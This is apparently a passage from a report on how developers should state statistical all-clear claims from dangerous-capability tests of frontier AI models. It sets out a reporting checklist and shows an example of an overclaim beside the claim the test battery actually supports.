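European law starts from a list of hazards. Prandi and colleagues say the Code of Practice asks developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to identify, assess and reduce large-scale risks, keep monitoring after release and report serious incidents. The capabilities on its list are described in words, such as the ability to find software vulnerabilities or assist in cyberattacks. To determine a sample size, the developer or regulator must first turn each description into a task and a threshold rate.

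Some older industries have standards that set out how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues cite ISO 26262 for electronic systems in cars and DO-178C for aircraft software. They found no equivalent for frontier AI, nor any standard guidelines on how developers should assess confidence in a safety case.

### A short reporting list

Until such a standard exists, a developer can make an all-clear claim checkable by reporting the following:

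- every hazard on the list, including any that the battery didn't test
- the version of the system, its tools and safeguards, and the effort spent on bringing out its abilities
- the task, threshold rate and null hypothesis for each domain
- the number of attempts, successes and separate task templates in each domain, with a one-sided upper bound
- the rule for combining the domains, the date it was fixed, and the highest chance that a system with a listed capability would pass
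- all reruns, abandoned runs, discarded results and changes to thresholds
- how often the procedure found the capability in positive controls
- the doubts that the error rate leaves out, and the changes that would require a new test

The claim should match what the evaluator can support. Kaur describes a test with 520 prompts and no harmful output. If the harm rate of concern is 1%, the developer may say that the result raises the odds that the system is safe rather than hazardous at least tenfold. If the rate of concern is 0.01%, the developer can claim only an upper bound of about one in 174 on the harm rate, and should state that bound instead of reporting that no harmful outputs appeared.

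For the running example, with at most three successes in each domain, the two versions of the claim might read as follows.

| Overclaim | What the battery supports |
|---|---|
| "We tested the system in ten hazard domains and are 95% confident that it has no hazardous capabilities." | "With safeguards removed, this version succeeded on at most 3 of 773 independent attempts in each of ten listed domains; if our tests detect successes reliably, a system with a true success rate of 1% or more on any of these tasks would pass the whole battery at most 5% of the time." |
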